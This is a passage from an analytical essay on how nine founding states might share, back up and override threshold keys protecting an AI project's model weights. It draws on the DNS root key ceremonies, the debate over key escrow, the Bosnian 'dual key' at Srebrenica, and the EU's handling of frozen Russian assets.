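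The threshold for the nine founders therefore stays at six as long as at least six of them can be reached. If four disappear, all five remaining founders must agree, so each has a veto.

The nine key holders might be the Five Eyes and four supply-chain states. If a war or an attacker cut off those four and the threshold fell to five, the Five Eyes could decrypt the weights by themselves, which the six-of-nine threshold prevents. The founders could set a minimum for the threshold, or they could lower it only for signed instructions, not for decryption. Zhang and colleagues assume that a holder who disappears never returns, but a government may well be back within a month, and the others could have decrypted the weights by then.

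Lowering the threshold also requires an extra piece of the key, since five shares don't contain enough to rebuild it. In one version, the sealed hardware holds a single extra share and releases it only after a challenge goes unanswered. Someone who broke into the hardware would still need the help of several real holders.

### Is the state absent, or refusing?

A founder that answers the challenge but won't approve a decryption is refusing, so the threshold does not change. Hacking Distributed also counts disagreement and blackmail as forms of paralysis, but the basic procedure covers only missing keys.

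Zhang and colleagues do extend it to one kind of refusal. When a customer and a professional custodian must both sign a payment and the custodian refuses, the custodian keeps its role only if its sealed hardware confirms that the customer failed to log in correctly, for instance by giving a wrong password. This works only when a machine can check the reason for refusing. No machine can check whether Japan has good reasons for thinking a model unsafe, so how to handle a deliberate refusal is a political question.

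The founders would also have to decide what counts as an answer. A government that has lost its share can still send an ambassador, so it is useful to ask for proof both that the government is there and that its share works.

| Founder's reply | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that its share works, but does not approve | It is refusing, or someone is coercing it | Negotiate, and leave the threshold alone |
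| Confirms its identity, but cannot use its share | The share is lost or out of reach | Repair the share, then change all the shares |
| Does not reply by the deadline | The share is lost, or the state is cut off or under attack | Try other channels before lowering the threshold |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the procedure is safe only if the accused holder has a channel that nobody can block. Zhang and colleagues rely on Bitcoin's public network for this, but a state at war may have lost its power stations, undersea cables and satellite links together. Anyone who wanted to remove its veto would only have to stop it from responding before the deadline. A one-day deadline may be long enough for a business partner, but a government recovering from an earthquake or a coup could need weeks. With a deadline that long, a system that really was paralysed would stay paralysed for weeks.

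Each founder could give several of its embassies a separate key that sends a life signal but can't approve anything. A thief who stole one could keep the state in the count after it had disappeared, which might prolong a paralysis but would not help to open the weights. The founders could therefore spread these keys much more widely than the shares. A state that intended to refuse approval would also have a strong reason to use them, since it could lose its veto by staying silent.

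## Who could hold a backup share?

A backup custodian is a person or body that holds a spare key share, or the means to restore one. If a founder's device fails, a custodian can replace the founder's share without help from six other governments. But the spare works as well as the original, so whoever holds it can act in the founder's place.

### How copies change the threshold

A custodian that holds copies of three founders' shares needs only three of the other founders to decrypt the weights, although the treaty requires six founders to take part. A custodian with six copies can decrypt them alone, and one with copies of all nine shares controls the system.

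Copies also weaken vetoes. Normally any four founders can block decryption by refusing. If the custodian has a copy of even one of those four founders' shares, it can supply the sixth share that the other five need.

If the custodian has the same 5% failure rates as the founders, letting it hold three copies would cut the yearly chance of paralysis from 0.064% to 0.011%, but raise the chance of a breach roughly a hundredfold, from 0.0001% to 0.011%. This is worthwhile only if a breach is less than about five times as bad as paralysis. On the earlier figures, choosing six of nine over five of nine makes sense only if a breach is at least 19 times as bad as paralysis, so founders who chose six for that reason should turn this custodian down.

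Three founders could accidentally place their backup shares with one custodian by separately hiring the same reputable vault company. A treaty could prevent this by requiring founders to register their custodians and by limiting how many copies anyone may hold.

### Backups inside the founder's own state

A founder could keep a second copy itself, which gives no outsider any power. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But a thief can take either one, so if each copy also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of theft rises from 5% to 9.75%.

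Splitting the share works better. The founder treats its share as a secret, applies Shamir's method again and gives the pieces to three agencies, say the foreign ministry, the central bank and the army. Any two can rebuild the share. It is lost only if at least two pieces are lost, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

A thief also needs two pieces, so the chance of theft falls to 0.7% as well. If all nine founders did this and failures were independent, paralysis would occur about once in three million years.

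That figure is not credible because it treats three agencies of one government as independent. An order from the prime minister or a successful coup would affect all three at once. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the founder's failure rate is about 1.7%, and the event accounts for more than half of that. The agencies are probably also headquartered in the same city, so one of them might keep its piece in an embassy abroad.

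Splitting a share protects it from broken devices, forgetful officials and ordinary thieves. It doesn't protect the share from the government itself, which can direct the agencies holding the pieces, but the government needs that control if the share is to represent its decision.

### Custodians outside the state

An outside custodian can survive a disaster that destroys everything the founder has. But using one only moves the trust somewhere else, as Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found for recovery in general.

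| Backup custodian | Who gains power | Who can reach the backup with force or law |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy in the same state | Whoever guards the copy | The founder's own government |
| Several agencies of that state | Any two agencies acting together | The founder's own government |
| A neutral state | The neutral government | Its own police and courts, and stronger states that threaten it |
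| An international organisation | Its staff and the states that direct them | The state where it keeps the share |
| The other founders jointly | Nobody, if at least six must agree | Each government reaches only its own piece |
| Private trustees | The trustees and their owners | Police and courts wherever they work |

A neutral state with a plain copy becomes a tenth key holder without having joined the project. It may stop being neutral, or be too weak to resist a large neighbour. An international organisation has no territory, so it depends on the state that hosts its vault. It may also answer to the same governments that share the key. If five of the nine founders could outvote the rest on its board and order it to release a share, they could get round the six-of-nine rule.

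Private trustees are the easiest to replace, and a founder could sue one that broke its contract. But damages wouldn't undo a leak of the weights, and a court could order a trustee to hand over the share.

The other founders could hold a backup share without lowering the number of states needed to decrypt the weights. Germany, for example, could split its share into eight pieces and give one to each of the others, so that any six of them could rebuild it. Those six could already decrypt the weights with their own shares, so they would gain nothing. If only five pieces were enough, five founders could rebuild Germany's share, add it to their own and decrypt the weights.

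With six pieces required, founders whose devices have failed could still recover their main shares, provided they kept the backup pieces well away from them. The founders could use the pieces to rebuild even four destroyed main shares, which is too many for the repair method described earlier. The arrangement wouldn't work if four governments were absent altogether, because their pieces would be missing too.

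### Sealed backups

A founder can also let an outside custodian store a copy that the custodian can't read:

1. The founder encrypts a copy of its share and gives the scrambled copy to the custodian.
2. It splits the key to that copy among the other eight founders and sets a threshold for opening it.
3. Anyone who wants to open the backup must notify the owner and all the other founders, and then wait, say, two weeks.
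4. If the owner objects, the request ends. If not, the custodian and the other founders send what they hold to the owner, who puts the share back together.

The threshold in the second step matters most. If opening the backup takes six founders, it gives them no new power, but it can't help when only five are left. If it takes five, the backup can end that paralysis, but those five and the custodian could also decrypt the weights whenever they liked. The other founders would then depend on the custodian to insist on the notice and the delay, because the encryption can't make anyone wait.

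The owner's right to object stops others from using the backup to bypass its veto. A government that has lost its share will welcome the request, and one that is withholding it will object. A government that is cut off cannot respond, so two weeks to object may be too short, for the same reason that a one-day deadline was too short for a life signal.

Backups also need replacing whenever the founders change their shares. If a custodian misses the change, the old backup is useless to its owner, but a thief who has five other old shares might still be able to use it.

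### How the internet keeps its root key

The Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, already has separate backup holders. Its top level, the root zone, lists where to find .com, .nl and the other top-level domains. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and these signatures ultimately depend on one root signing key. IANA, a service of the non-profit internet coordinator ICANN, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two American facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

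About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the facilities for a scripted, filmed ceremony. They use the root key to sign the working keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires staff to have three of a facility's seven "crypto officers" to use the root key. Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box in the facility, and the box contains a card that helps activate the device that stores the root key. To restore a lost root key, staff need five of seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders. Their cards unlock encrypted backups that never leave the facilities, so reading a backup takes both IANA and five recovery holders.

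At the 5% failure rates, too few crypto officers would be available in 0.0006% of years, and enough would be corrupt or robbed in 0.38%. For the recovery holders, the two figures are reversed. This division seems sensible to me because routine signing has to keep going and takes place on camera, whereas recovery is rare and could put the key into new equipment.

None of the volunteers may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The recovery holders must prove every year that they still have their cards. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they also travel to a ceremony every five years to have the cards tested or updated, and they must be ready to attend an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 12 vetted people in reserve,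 in case a holder steps down. The policy publishes the PIN, 11223344 for every card, so the system evidently relies on who holds the cards and not on a secret code.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing a lock when the safe's bolt would not move, even with the right combination. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes how a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off the lock's defences. The volunteers had flown in from around the world, and staff worried that they would have to leave before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) mentions a complete replica of the facility in Virginia, where staff could have held the ceremony if the drilling had failed.

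Then the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling. Davies, who runs IANA, called their dispersal around the world "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". In a disaster, staff could operate the facilities without the minimum number of volunteers, but nobody had properly defined when this was allowed. Staff considered drilling open the volunteers' boxes and, as a last resort, leaving the root zone unsigned.

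For a key signing ceremony during the COVID-19 pandemic, four of the seven crypto officers posted their box keys to four staff members in Los Angeles. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reported that the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags. Staff opened the bags only during the ceremony, while the officers watched by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reported that seven people were in the building. Those present signed nine months of material instead of three, and IANA released it one quarter at a time.

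When Davies set out the options on a mailing list that March, Sergey Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. IANA held a similar ceremony in February 2021, when, as Pavez (2020) had announced, seven local staff produced signatures for another nine months. The two ceremonies together covered 18 months, and no outside volunteer was in the room for either.

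The arrangement has changed since then, but not fundamentally. In a disaster, IANA's policy now lets staff sign further ahead if the executives of both organisations that sign for the root zone approve. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records new cards for the recovery holders in April 2024 and a new root key the following day. ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years after the first change in 2018, but the pandemic and a switch to new hardware delayed the next change. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN reported that the change had gone to plan but was looking into reports of problems on some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

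In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020), Davies asked whether IANA should add facilities or keep a standby key elsewhere. More facilities would make the system harder to disable, but each would be another place to defend, and each would sit unused for longer, during which somebody might tamper with it unnoticed. A standby key would have to be stored separately from the main key and just as securely. The nine founders would face the same difficulty with any custodian's vault.

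### Where the comparison stops

The root key's holders are individuals IANA chose from applicants. The current recovery holders come from New Zealand, Czechia, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States, but they do not represent those governments. They can't threaten an embargo or send an army. Their record shows that people will look after a card for years and turn up when asked, but it can't show how nine governments would behave in a dispute.

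The volunteers also have no final veto. If the crypto officers are unavailable and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) calls for staff to film themselves drilling open the boxes. If the root key is lost and the recovery holders are unavailable, staff make and publish a temporary one. This works because the volunteers' main job is to reassure everyone else that IANA is behaving properly. In an AI project, the host state would be able to force open the boxes, even though it is one of the parties the shared key is supposed to restrain.

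Davies explains that IANA mainly guards against undetected access, because it can replace the root key if it notices an intrusion. This approach is reasonable for a signing key but would protect the founders' decryption key much less.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008, showed a design closer to the founders', in which several organisations would each hold a fragment of the root key. Today IANA operates the key by itself, so the internet's experience provides little evidence about independent organisations that each control a share.

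### The case against escrow

Leaving spare keys with a third party is called key escrow, and security researchers have opposed one form of it for almost 30 years. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which officials would have a master key. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued that such systems need a highly sensitive secret that stays available for years, which gives attackers a new target and insiders something to abuse. The systems also open a second route to the data, outside the owner's control. They said splitting the key among several agents would not remove these problems.

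The US government gave up on escrow in 2000. When American and British leaders again demanded access to encrypted messages, all eleven of those researchers and four others responded. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) found that the danger had grown because many more systems now depended on encryption. They pointed to recent attacks on the US Office of Personnel Management, where many federal agencies lost sensitive data because of the office's poor security. They thought jurisdiction might be the biggest obstacle, since every government would want the same access and somebody would have to decide which ones could have it.

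Members of a joint AI project can reply that they have agreed to the backups. The founders would be protecting their own key, and every owner would know when somebody asked to open its backup, whereas police wanted to read other people's data without telling them.

The 1997 paper supports much of this reply. It distinguishes the needs of governments from those of data owners, who don't have to recover keys in secret and can seldom justify a round-the-clock service. It lists secret sharing among the sensible precautions for stored data that nobody can reproduce. American rules at the time called for police to have keys within two hours, and the 2015 paper says such haste makes it impractical to keep keys offline or split them, as engineers normally would with very valuable keys. A founder that can wait two weeks can use both precautions. The project also has only nine shares to protect, while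 the police proposals covered millions of users.

But a custodian with three founders' shares is just as attractive to a spy, and just as exposed to a dishonest employee, whether or not the founders agreed to use it. Jurisdiction also remains a problem, because the custodian has to be located in some country.

The comparison with ordinary data owners is also weaker than it looks. Abelson and colleagues had in mind a few people who know each other and often work in the same place. For them, recovering a key is like replacing a lost office key. The nine founders are splitting their key because they don't trust each other that much. The paper recommends keeping a readable backup in case an employee refuses to decrypt important files, but a readable copy of the weights would defeat the purpose of splitting the key.

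Consent can also end when a government loses an election. Its successor might want nothing to do with the project, yet the backup already handed over would still work. The reply is therefore convincing only if the owner can object each time somebody asks to open the backup, and can withdraw it by having the founders change all the shares.

Abelson and colleagues also argue that nobody ever needs to recover a lost signing key, because the owner can replace it. If the founders agree in advance on who may authorise a replacement, they need backups only for the decryption key.

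## What happens when a state refuses to use its key?

A founder that refuses to use its key may be doing what the others gave it the key to do. If Japan thinks a model is dangerous, it can help keep the weights locked by withholding its share. But Japan could also withhold its share to get cheaper access to the model, or a data centre on its own soil. The other founders may struggle to tell these motives apart, since a government that wants a better deal has a strong incentive to say it is worried about safety.

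The two motives also mix. A founder might approve a deployment only if the project runs another month of tests, or only if the founder's companies get a discount. Only the first condition concerns the deployment itself, but both work because the others need the founder's key share.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose state A loses 1 unit a day during a stoppage and state B loses 10, perhaps because B's ministries rely on the model and A hardly uses it. If each can bear a loss of 100 units, A can hold out for 100 days and B for only 10. If B expects the stoppage to last 30 days, it would lose 300 units, so it gains by paying A anything less than that to end the stoppage today.

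A would lose 30 units over the same month, so it would gain from ending the stoppage even without a payment. It can ask for more because B loses more from each day of waiting. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked this out in 1982, in a model where two sides take turns making offers and each side loses a fixed amount for every day without agreement.

Suppose A and B take turns making offers on how to divide 100 units, and each day of delay loses A 1 unit and B 10. If B makes the offer on the last possible day, A gets nothing. The day before, A makes the offer. B could wait and take all 100, but it would lose 10 by waiting, so it accepts 90 and A gets 10. One day earlier, B makes the offer, and A accepts 9 because it would get 10 the next day but lose 1 by waiting. The day before that, B accepts 81 and A gets 19. Every two extra days of possible delay add 9 units to A's share, so in a dispute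 that could last 22 days, A can demand all 100 on the first day and B does no better by refusing.

Real governments don't know each other's costs this precisely, and they bluff. A state may have to let the system stop for a while to prove that it can bear the loss. B might also be able to switch to another model. If switching cost 60 units, B would never pay A more than 60.

In the nine-founder design, one founder can rarely block decryption alone, because blocking it takes four. If exactly four refuse, the other five need only one of them to cooperate, and they will deal with whichever asks for least. The remaining three then get nothing. But if accidents have already made three shares unavailable, the project needs all six that are left, and any one of those founders can set its own terms for cooperating.

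### The Bosnian dual key

From August 1993, during the war in Bosnia, both the UN and NATO had to approve air strikes. People called this the "dual key", but there was no physical key, and NATO's aircraft could have taken off without the UN's permission.

The UN had a peacekeeping force in Bosnia called the UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR). In the spring of 1993, the Security Council declared "safe areas" in Srebrenica and five other besieged places, which were under attack mainly by Bosnian Serb forces. According to *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's record of a conference of former officials in The Hague, the UN estimated that protecting all six would take 34,000 more troops. The Council settled for 7,600 and the threat of air power. Its resolution called for "close coordination" with the UN over air attacks but did not specify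 who would make the final decision.

Jenonne Walker, a White House official at the time, told the conference that the US had tried to keep the UN Secretary-General from getting a veto. NATO still included the dual key in a statement on 9 August 1993. According to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the Secretary-General would authorise the first use of air power. After that, air strikes needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, each with authority from his own side.

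By 1995 the main UN decision-makers were Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, and Bernard Janvier, the French general who commanded the UN forces. Both worked from Zagreb, in neighbouring Croatia. An American admiral, Leighton Smith, held NATO's key. Rupert Smith, the British general who commanded UNPROFOR from Sarajevo, could ask for strikes but needed approval from Zagreb.

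The risks of a raid differed greatly between governments. The US, which pressed hardest for bombing, had no ground troops in Bosnia, while Britain, France and the Netherlands had troops there within reach of Serb guns.

The arrangement seemed to work at first. After a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market in February 1994, the UN asked NATO to authorise strikes. NATO gave the Serbs ten days to pull back their heavy weapons, and they moved most of them without NATO dropping a bomb. Two months later, the UN called in aircraft to defend Goražde, another safe area, and the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

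UN commanders then began to attach conditions to their consent. Bucknam's *Responsibility of Command* (2003) describes how Michael Rose, Rupert Smith's predecessor, used the dual key to delay strikes while he warned the Serbs, and to control the choice of targets. In November 1994 Rose's superior used it to limit an attack on Udbina airfield, and soon afterwards to block further raids on Serb air defences. These officers were bargaining with their key to protect their own soldiers and to defend their view of the mission.

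### The hostages

On 7 May 1995 a Serb mortar round killed eleven people in Sarajevo. Rupert Smith asked for air strikes and Akashi refused. Later that month the Serbs took heavy weapons out of UN collection points around the city and ignored a deadline to return them. This time Akashi agreed, authorising strikes at 4.20 pm on 25 May. Thirteen minutes later a NATO officer told him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers.

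The Serbs shelled several safe areas in response, and one shell killed 71 people in Tuzla. After a second raid the next day, they seized UN soldiers and observers and handcuffed some of them to possible targets. By that afternoon, more than 400 UN personnel were hostages or could not leave their positions.

Smith had foreseen this. He told the 2015 conference that he had telephoned the governments with troops in Bosnia and warned them of the risk, and that they had agreed. "Two bombings later, they were not ok," he said. On 28 May President Clinton's advisers agreed to an unannounced pause in the bombing. The next day Janvier ordered that the safety of UN personnel come before carrying out the mandate. Wim Kok, then the Dutch prime minister, said nobody had told his government about the pause, although Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica.

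The Serbs released the hostages in June. Hasan Muratović, a Bosnian minister during the war, maintained at the conference that Janvier had bought their freedom by promising to end air strikes. Janvier met the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, on 4 June, and both men's notes of the meeting include Mladić's demand but no promise. The United Nations inquiry also found no evidence of a deal.

### Srebrenica

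Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July. The Dutch battalion there could request "close air support", which, unlike wider air strikes, was limited to forces firing at peacekeepers. A request had to go through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo before reaching Zagreb, and it could fail at any stage.

| Request in July 1995 | What the UN did |
|---|---|
| 6 July, after tanks fired at a Dutch observation post | The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it |
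| 8 July, as Serb forces closed in on the same post | The chief of staff discouraged it again, and the Serbs took the post |
| 10 July, evening, as Serb infantry approached the town | It reached Zagreb, where Janvier put it off until morning |
| 11 July, morning | Akashi approved it at 12.17 pm |

The table follows the United Nations account. Bucknam writes that the Dutch officers in Srebrenica and Sarajevo discussed air support on 6 July but chose not to request it, because they expected a refusal or feared escalation. He dates the first request to the morning of 10 July, so in his account the holders of the UN key had no request to refuse until then.

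Either way, officials in Zagreb knew little. On 9 July an aide assured Akashi that no request had arrived there, which was technically true because officials in Sarajevo had not passed any on. On 10 July a UN official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the earlier requests, and nobody in the UN Secretariat seems to have known of them.

Cees Nicolai, the chief of staff in Sarajevo, told the 2015 conference that Janvier would approve air power only as a last resort, after the Dutch had fired their own weapons. Nicolai therefore ordered the battalion to block the roads into the town so that these conditions would be met if the Serbs attacked. The Dutch commander called it "an impossible mission".

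On the evening of 10 July Janvier had his staff ask the Dutch government for its view. The government said it would accept his decision, even if the Serbs retaliated against the Dutch soldiers they had already captured. By then it was dark and the fighting had reportedly stopped, so Janvier asked for aircraft to be ready at six the next morning.

Then the Dutch troops in Srebrenica and their headquarters misunderstood each other. The Dutch went to their bunkers at about seven, expecting a massive bombardment to begin without further word from them, while headquarters waited for them to report a new attack. The aircraft circled for hours and went back to Italy to refuel, and at about eleven the Serbs resumed their advance. That morning Akashi had turned down the Secretary-General's offer to delegate to him the authority to call in air strikes.

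The Dutch government had no key, but it stopped a raid that both key holders had approved. A Serb flag was flying in the town by 2.07 pm, and about half an hour later two aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and shell the refugees, and the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, asked Akashi to call off the attack, which he did. Bucknam adds that Voorhoeve also telephoned a Dutch officer at NATO's air operations centre in Italy. An American general wanted to continue, but the air controller on the ground sent the aircraft away.

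Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys.

### Moving the key

Ministers met in London on 21 July and warned the Serbs that an attack on Goražde would bring a "substantial and decisive response". In private, governments disagreed about the UN's key. By Bucknam's account, two senior American officials reportedly wanted to abolish it. Britain insisted on keeping it. The governments provisionally agreed to transfer the decision from UN civilians to Rupert Smith, but that would have bypassed Janvier, a French general, and France had more soldiers in Bosnia than any other country. On 26 July the Secretary-General delegated the UN key to Janvier, who could pass the authority for close air support on to Smith.

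On 28 August another mortar attack on the Sarajevo market killed 37 people. Janvier was away on personal business, so Smith temporarily held his key. Smith first made sure that a column of UN troops got out of Serb-held territory, while keeping Mladić from suspecting anything. Then he turned the key at about eight in the evening, without consulting his superiors or the governments whose troops he commanded. Officials at UN headquarters in New York found out six hours later. NATO aircraft attacked early on 30 August, and the campaign helped to end the war.

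### Was the rule to blame?

Participants in the 2015 conference agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response, and the timetable supports their view. The Dutch blocking positions came under attack at about 6.30 pm on 10 July, and Zagreb took nearly 18 hours to approve air support.

But the rule caused no delay on 25 May, when Akashi approved a raid and aircraft carried it out within 15 minutes. The August campaign also needed both keys, and it went ahead. By then UN civilians no longer had to approve each strike, the peacekeepers were less exposed, and the leading governments had decided to fight.

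The United Nations report attributes the limited use of air power mainly to a lack of will. Kofi Annan, who signed it as Secretary-General, had run UN peacekeeping in 1995, so he was partly judging himself. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been deeply reluctant to use air power because they feared that the UN would become a party to the war, that they could not stop the bombing once it began, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid, and that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. He thought the hostage crisis showed that these worries had merit, but he still concluded that the UN had been wrong to announce so often that it would bomb only as a last resort.

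David Harland, who wrote the 1999 report, told the conference that the Security Council's resolution contained "plenty of language" to permit force if governments had wanted to use it. Akashi disagreed, saying he had read the resolution dozens of times without making sense of it.

Bucknam, a US Air Force colonel, doubts that a faster answer would have saved the town. The attackers numbered a few thousand at most and had hidden their heavy weapons. Because of a Serb missile battery, NATO could fly there safely only in large escorted groups and for limited periods. The Serbs could watch the aircraft come and go, and they held Dutch prisoners from early on.

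This argument is persuasive about the last two days but less so about the first three. Serb documents and officials suggest that the attackers at first meant to take only part of the enclave, and decided to take the whole town around 9 July, after meeting so little resistance. A few bombs on 6 July might have changed that decision, even if they could not have defended Srebrenica. Nobody can know, and the Serbs might equally have responded by taking more hostages.

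Abolishing the UN's key would probably not have been enough, because unwilling governments would instead have refused in NATO, which also acts by consensus. According to Bucknam, Dutch objections there overrode American demands for air strikes on 9 July. On balance, unwilling governments did more damage than the two-key rule, although the rule let them block action at several points and made it hard to see who had refused. Governments changed their minds and moved the key in the same few days, so the two causes can't be cleanly separated.

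The nine founders could at least prevent hidden refusals, although a government could still choose to refuse. Every request to use the key should go to all the founders at once, and only a named official in each government should be able to refuse it, on the record. A cautious officer halfway up the chain of command could then no longer turn down a request that his government never saw.

### Acting without the refusing member

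Over decades, international institutions have found ways to act when a member won't agree, the mildest of which is abstention. The UN Charter requires substantive decisions of the Security Council to have the "concurring votes of the permanent members", which read literally makes every abstention by one of the five a veto. But the Council has long not counted abstentions as vetoes, a practice the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971, so a permanent member can let a decision through without endorsing it.

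The EU has a more formal version for foreign policy. A country that abstains can declare that it won't apply the decision itself, while accepting that the decision binds the Union. If the countries that do this make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails.

In a six-of-nine key-sharing scheme, abstaining has the same effect as opposing, because either way the founder withholds its share. To avoid helping the opponents, a neutral founder would have to contribute its share and record that it didn't endorse the result, which its voters might not consider neutral. Machines that check signed instructions could instead accept signed abstentions and require approval from two thirds of the founders that take a side. With three abstentions, four approvals would then be enough instead of the usual six, so the founders would probably want to set a minimum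 number of approvals.

Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a member objects in time. NATO uses this method, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. A government that dislikes a proposal has to say so, and many decide objecting isn't worth the trouble.

With a key, silence amounts to refusal, because a founder that does nothing contributes no share. Silence could count as consent only if someone released a spare share at the deadline. Like the life-signal deadline, this would endanger a founder that had been cut off.

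Consensus minus one is a harsher rule. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, made its decisions by consensus, so every member had a veto, including one accused of breaking the rules. In January 1992 its ministers agreed in Prague that in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, the other members could act without the consent of the state concerned, but only by taking political steps outside that state's territory. That July they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia.

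The exception removes only one state's veto, so a single ally of that state can still block the decision. Belarus has been able to protect Russia this way since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Lowering the threshold from nine of nine to eight of nine is a different reform from the Prague rule, which names the state that loses its veto and requires a reason. An eight-of-nine key lets any eight founders ignore the ninth on any subject, whether it has broken the treaty or has only noticed a problem with the model. The six-of-nine design already goes further, since it lets any six founders ignore the other three.

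### The frozen Russian assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze roughly €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of them held at Euroclear, a financial depository in Brussels. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 member states had to renew every six months, so any one government could release the money by refusing to renew. Hungary had repeatedly threatened vetoes to win concessions on other matters.

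On 12 December 2025 the EU moved its freeze on Russian money to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article lets the Council, where the member governments vote, take measures suited to the economic situation when there are severe difficulties. The EU argued that returning the money to Russia would endanger the European economy. Measures under Article 122 need only a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population, so the change passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

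The change also reversed what happened if governments did nothing. Under the old rule the freeze would lapse unless everybody agreed to continue it. Under the new one it lasts without six-monthly renewals, so a government that wants to release the money has to find allies. (Chips whose licences expire unless every member renews them would give each member the power that Hungary lost.)

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the move unlawful. His objection has some force, because the treaties require unanimity for foreign policy and Article 122 is in the chapter on economic policy. Supporters could answer that the treaty offered both routes and that the article is meant for threats to the economy. The EU's courts can annul a measure that rests on the wrong legal basis, so such a bypass can be challenged afterwards.

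Outvoting Hungary did not remove the leverage of Belgium, which held most of the frozen money. A week after the vote, EU leaders discussed using that money to back a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that it would be left to face Russian lawsuits and retaliation, and the leaders chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. The founders of an AI project would face a similar problem if they outvoted a host state but still needed its data centres.

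### When there is no other article

In Bosnia and in Brussels, governments found a way around the deadlock after it arose. They could do so because people enforced the old rule, and people can accept a new interpretation. Reinterpreting the rule does not work when the rule is a threshold on a decryption key. If decrypting the weights takes six shares and only five of the nine founders agree, no majority vote or court judgment can substitute for the missing share.

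The five can still get in without the other four if someone has already set up another route, such as a backup share or an emergency procedure. Otherwise, they must persuade one of the four to use its key. A court could order a refusing government to hand over its share, but the government could ignore the order.

Signing keys are less rigid because whoever controls the machines may be able to make them accept a new key, much as the EU adopted a different article. The host state would often have that power, as it would when replacing a lost signing key.

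For a small founder, the rigidity may be the main attraction. New Zealand can't stop the US from finding lawyers to argue around a legal veto, and a veto that lasts only until the majority badly wants something gives little protection. In Bosnia this happened quickly, and the Secretary-General had handed the UN's key to a general five days after the London meeting. Most people now think that change was right, but the nine founders would be designing their system without knowing who will later want to override a veto, or why. If the US tried to take over the project, its partners would be glad that it could not get a sixth share by reinterpreting the rules.

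There is also a good case for flexibility. Nobody who drafted the dual key in 1993 foresaw Srebrenica, and the people who write an AI treaty will miss things too. If the rule turns out to be badly wrong, a flexible institution can correct it, while a project with a rigid threshold needs help from the states that are blocking it. Rigidity also lets a state demand more for its consent. In the earlier example, B would pay no more than 60 units if it had an alternative that cost 60. Without that alternative, A could ask for the full 100.

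A founding government that fears being trapped by a future veto may also prepare in secret, by keeping an illicit copy of the weights or arranging for its engineers to get into the data centre. A lawful way out would reduce that temptation, and a court could review its use.

The argument for fixed rules is strongest for decryption, because an improper release of the weights is permanent. It is weaker for instructions to machines that the project still controls, since the founders can usually stop them. The founders could keep six of nine keys as a hard limit on decrypting the weights and let a treaty body change the rules for routine operations by a large majority. A founder's veto over those operations would then be more like Hungary's veto in the EU, which worked until the other members used Article 122 to get around it.

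## What if a state is coerced, or two governments claim its key?

A veto protects New Zealand only if New Zealand decides how to use it. Someone who can put enough pressure on its government, or on the officials who look after its share of the key, can control that decision.

In the six-of-nine design, an outsider has to coerce six founders to get an action approved but only four to block it, so the threshold protects much better against coerced approvals than against coerced refusals.

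Coercion is easier for a founder, which already has one share. Suppose the US pressures the other eight founders, and each has an independent 30% chance of giving in. The US would get the five it needs to open the weights about 6% of the time, and the three it needs to keep them locked about 45% of the time. Often it would need to coerce fewer. For example, if the other Five Eyes members already agreed with it, coercing one supply-chain state would be enough to open the weights.

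Coerced refusals usually do less lasting harm, because they end when the pressure ends. But they are harder to notice, since a frightened government can say it has safety concerns.

### Who can apply the pressure

A stronger ally can threaten to impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. Smaller states can make threats too. In his Forethought note, MacAskill imagines that some countries might threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war to stop the US from building AGI alone.

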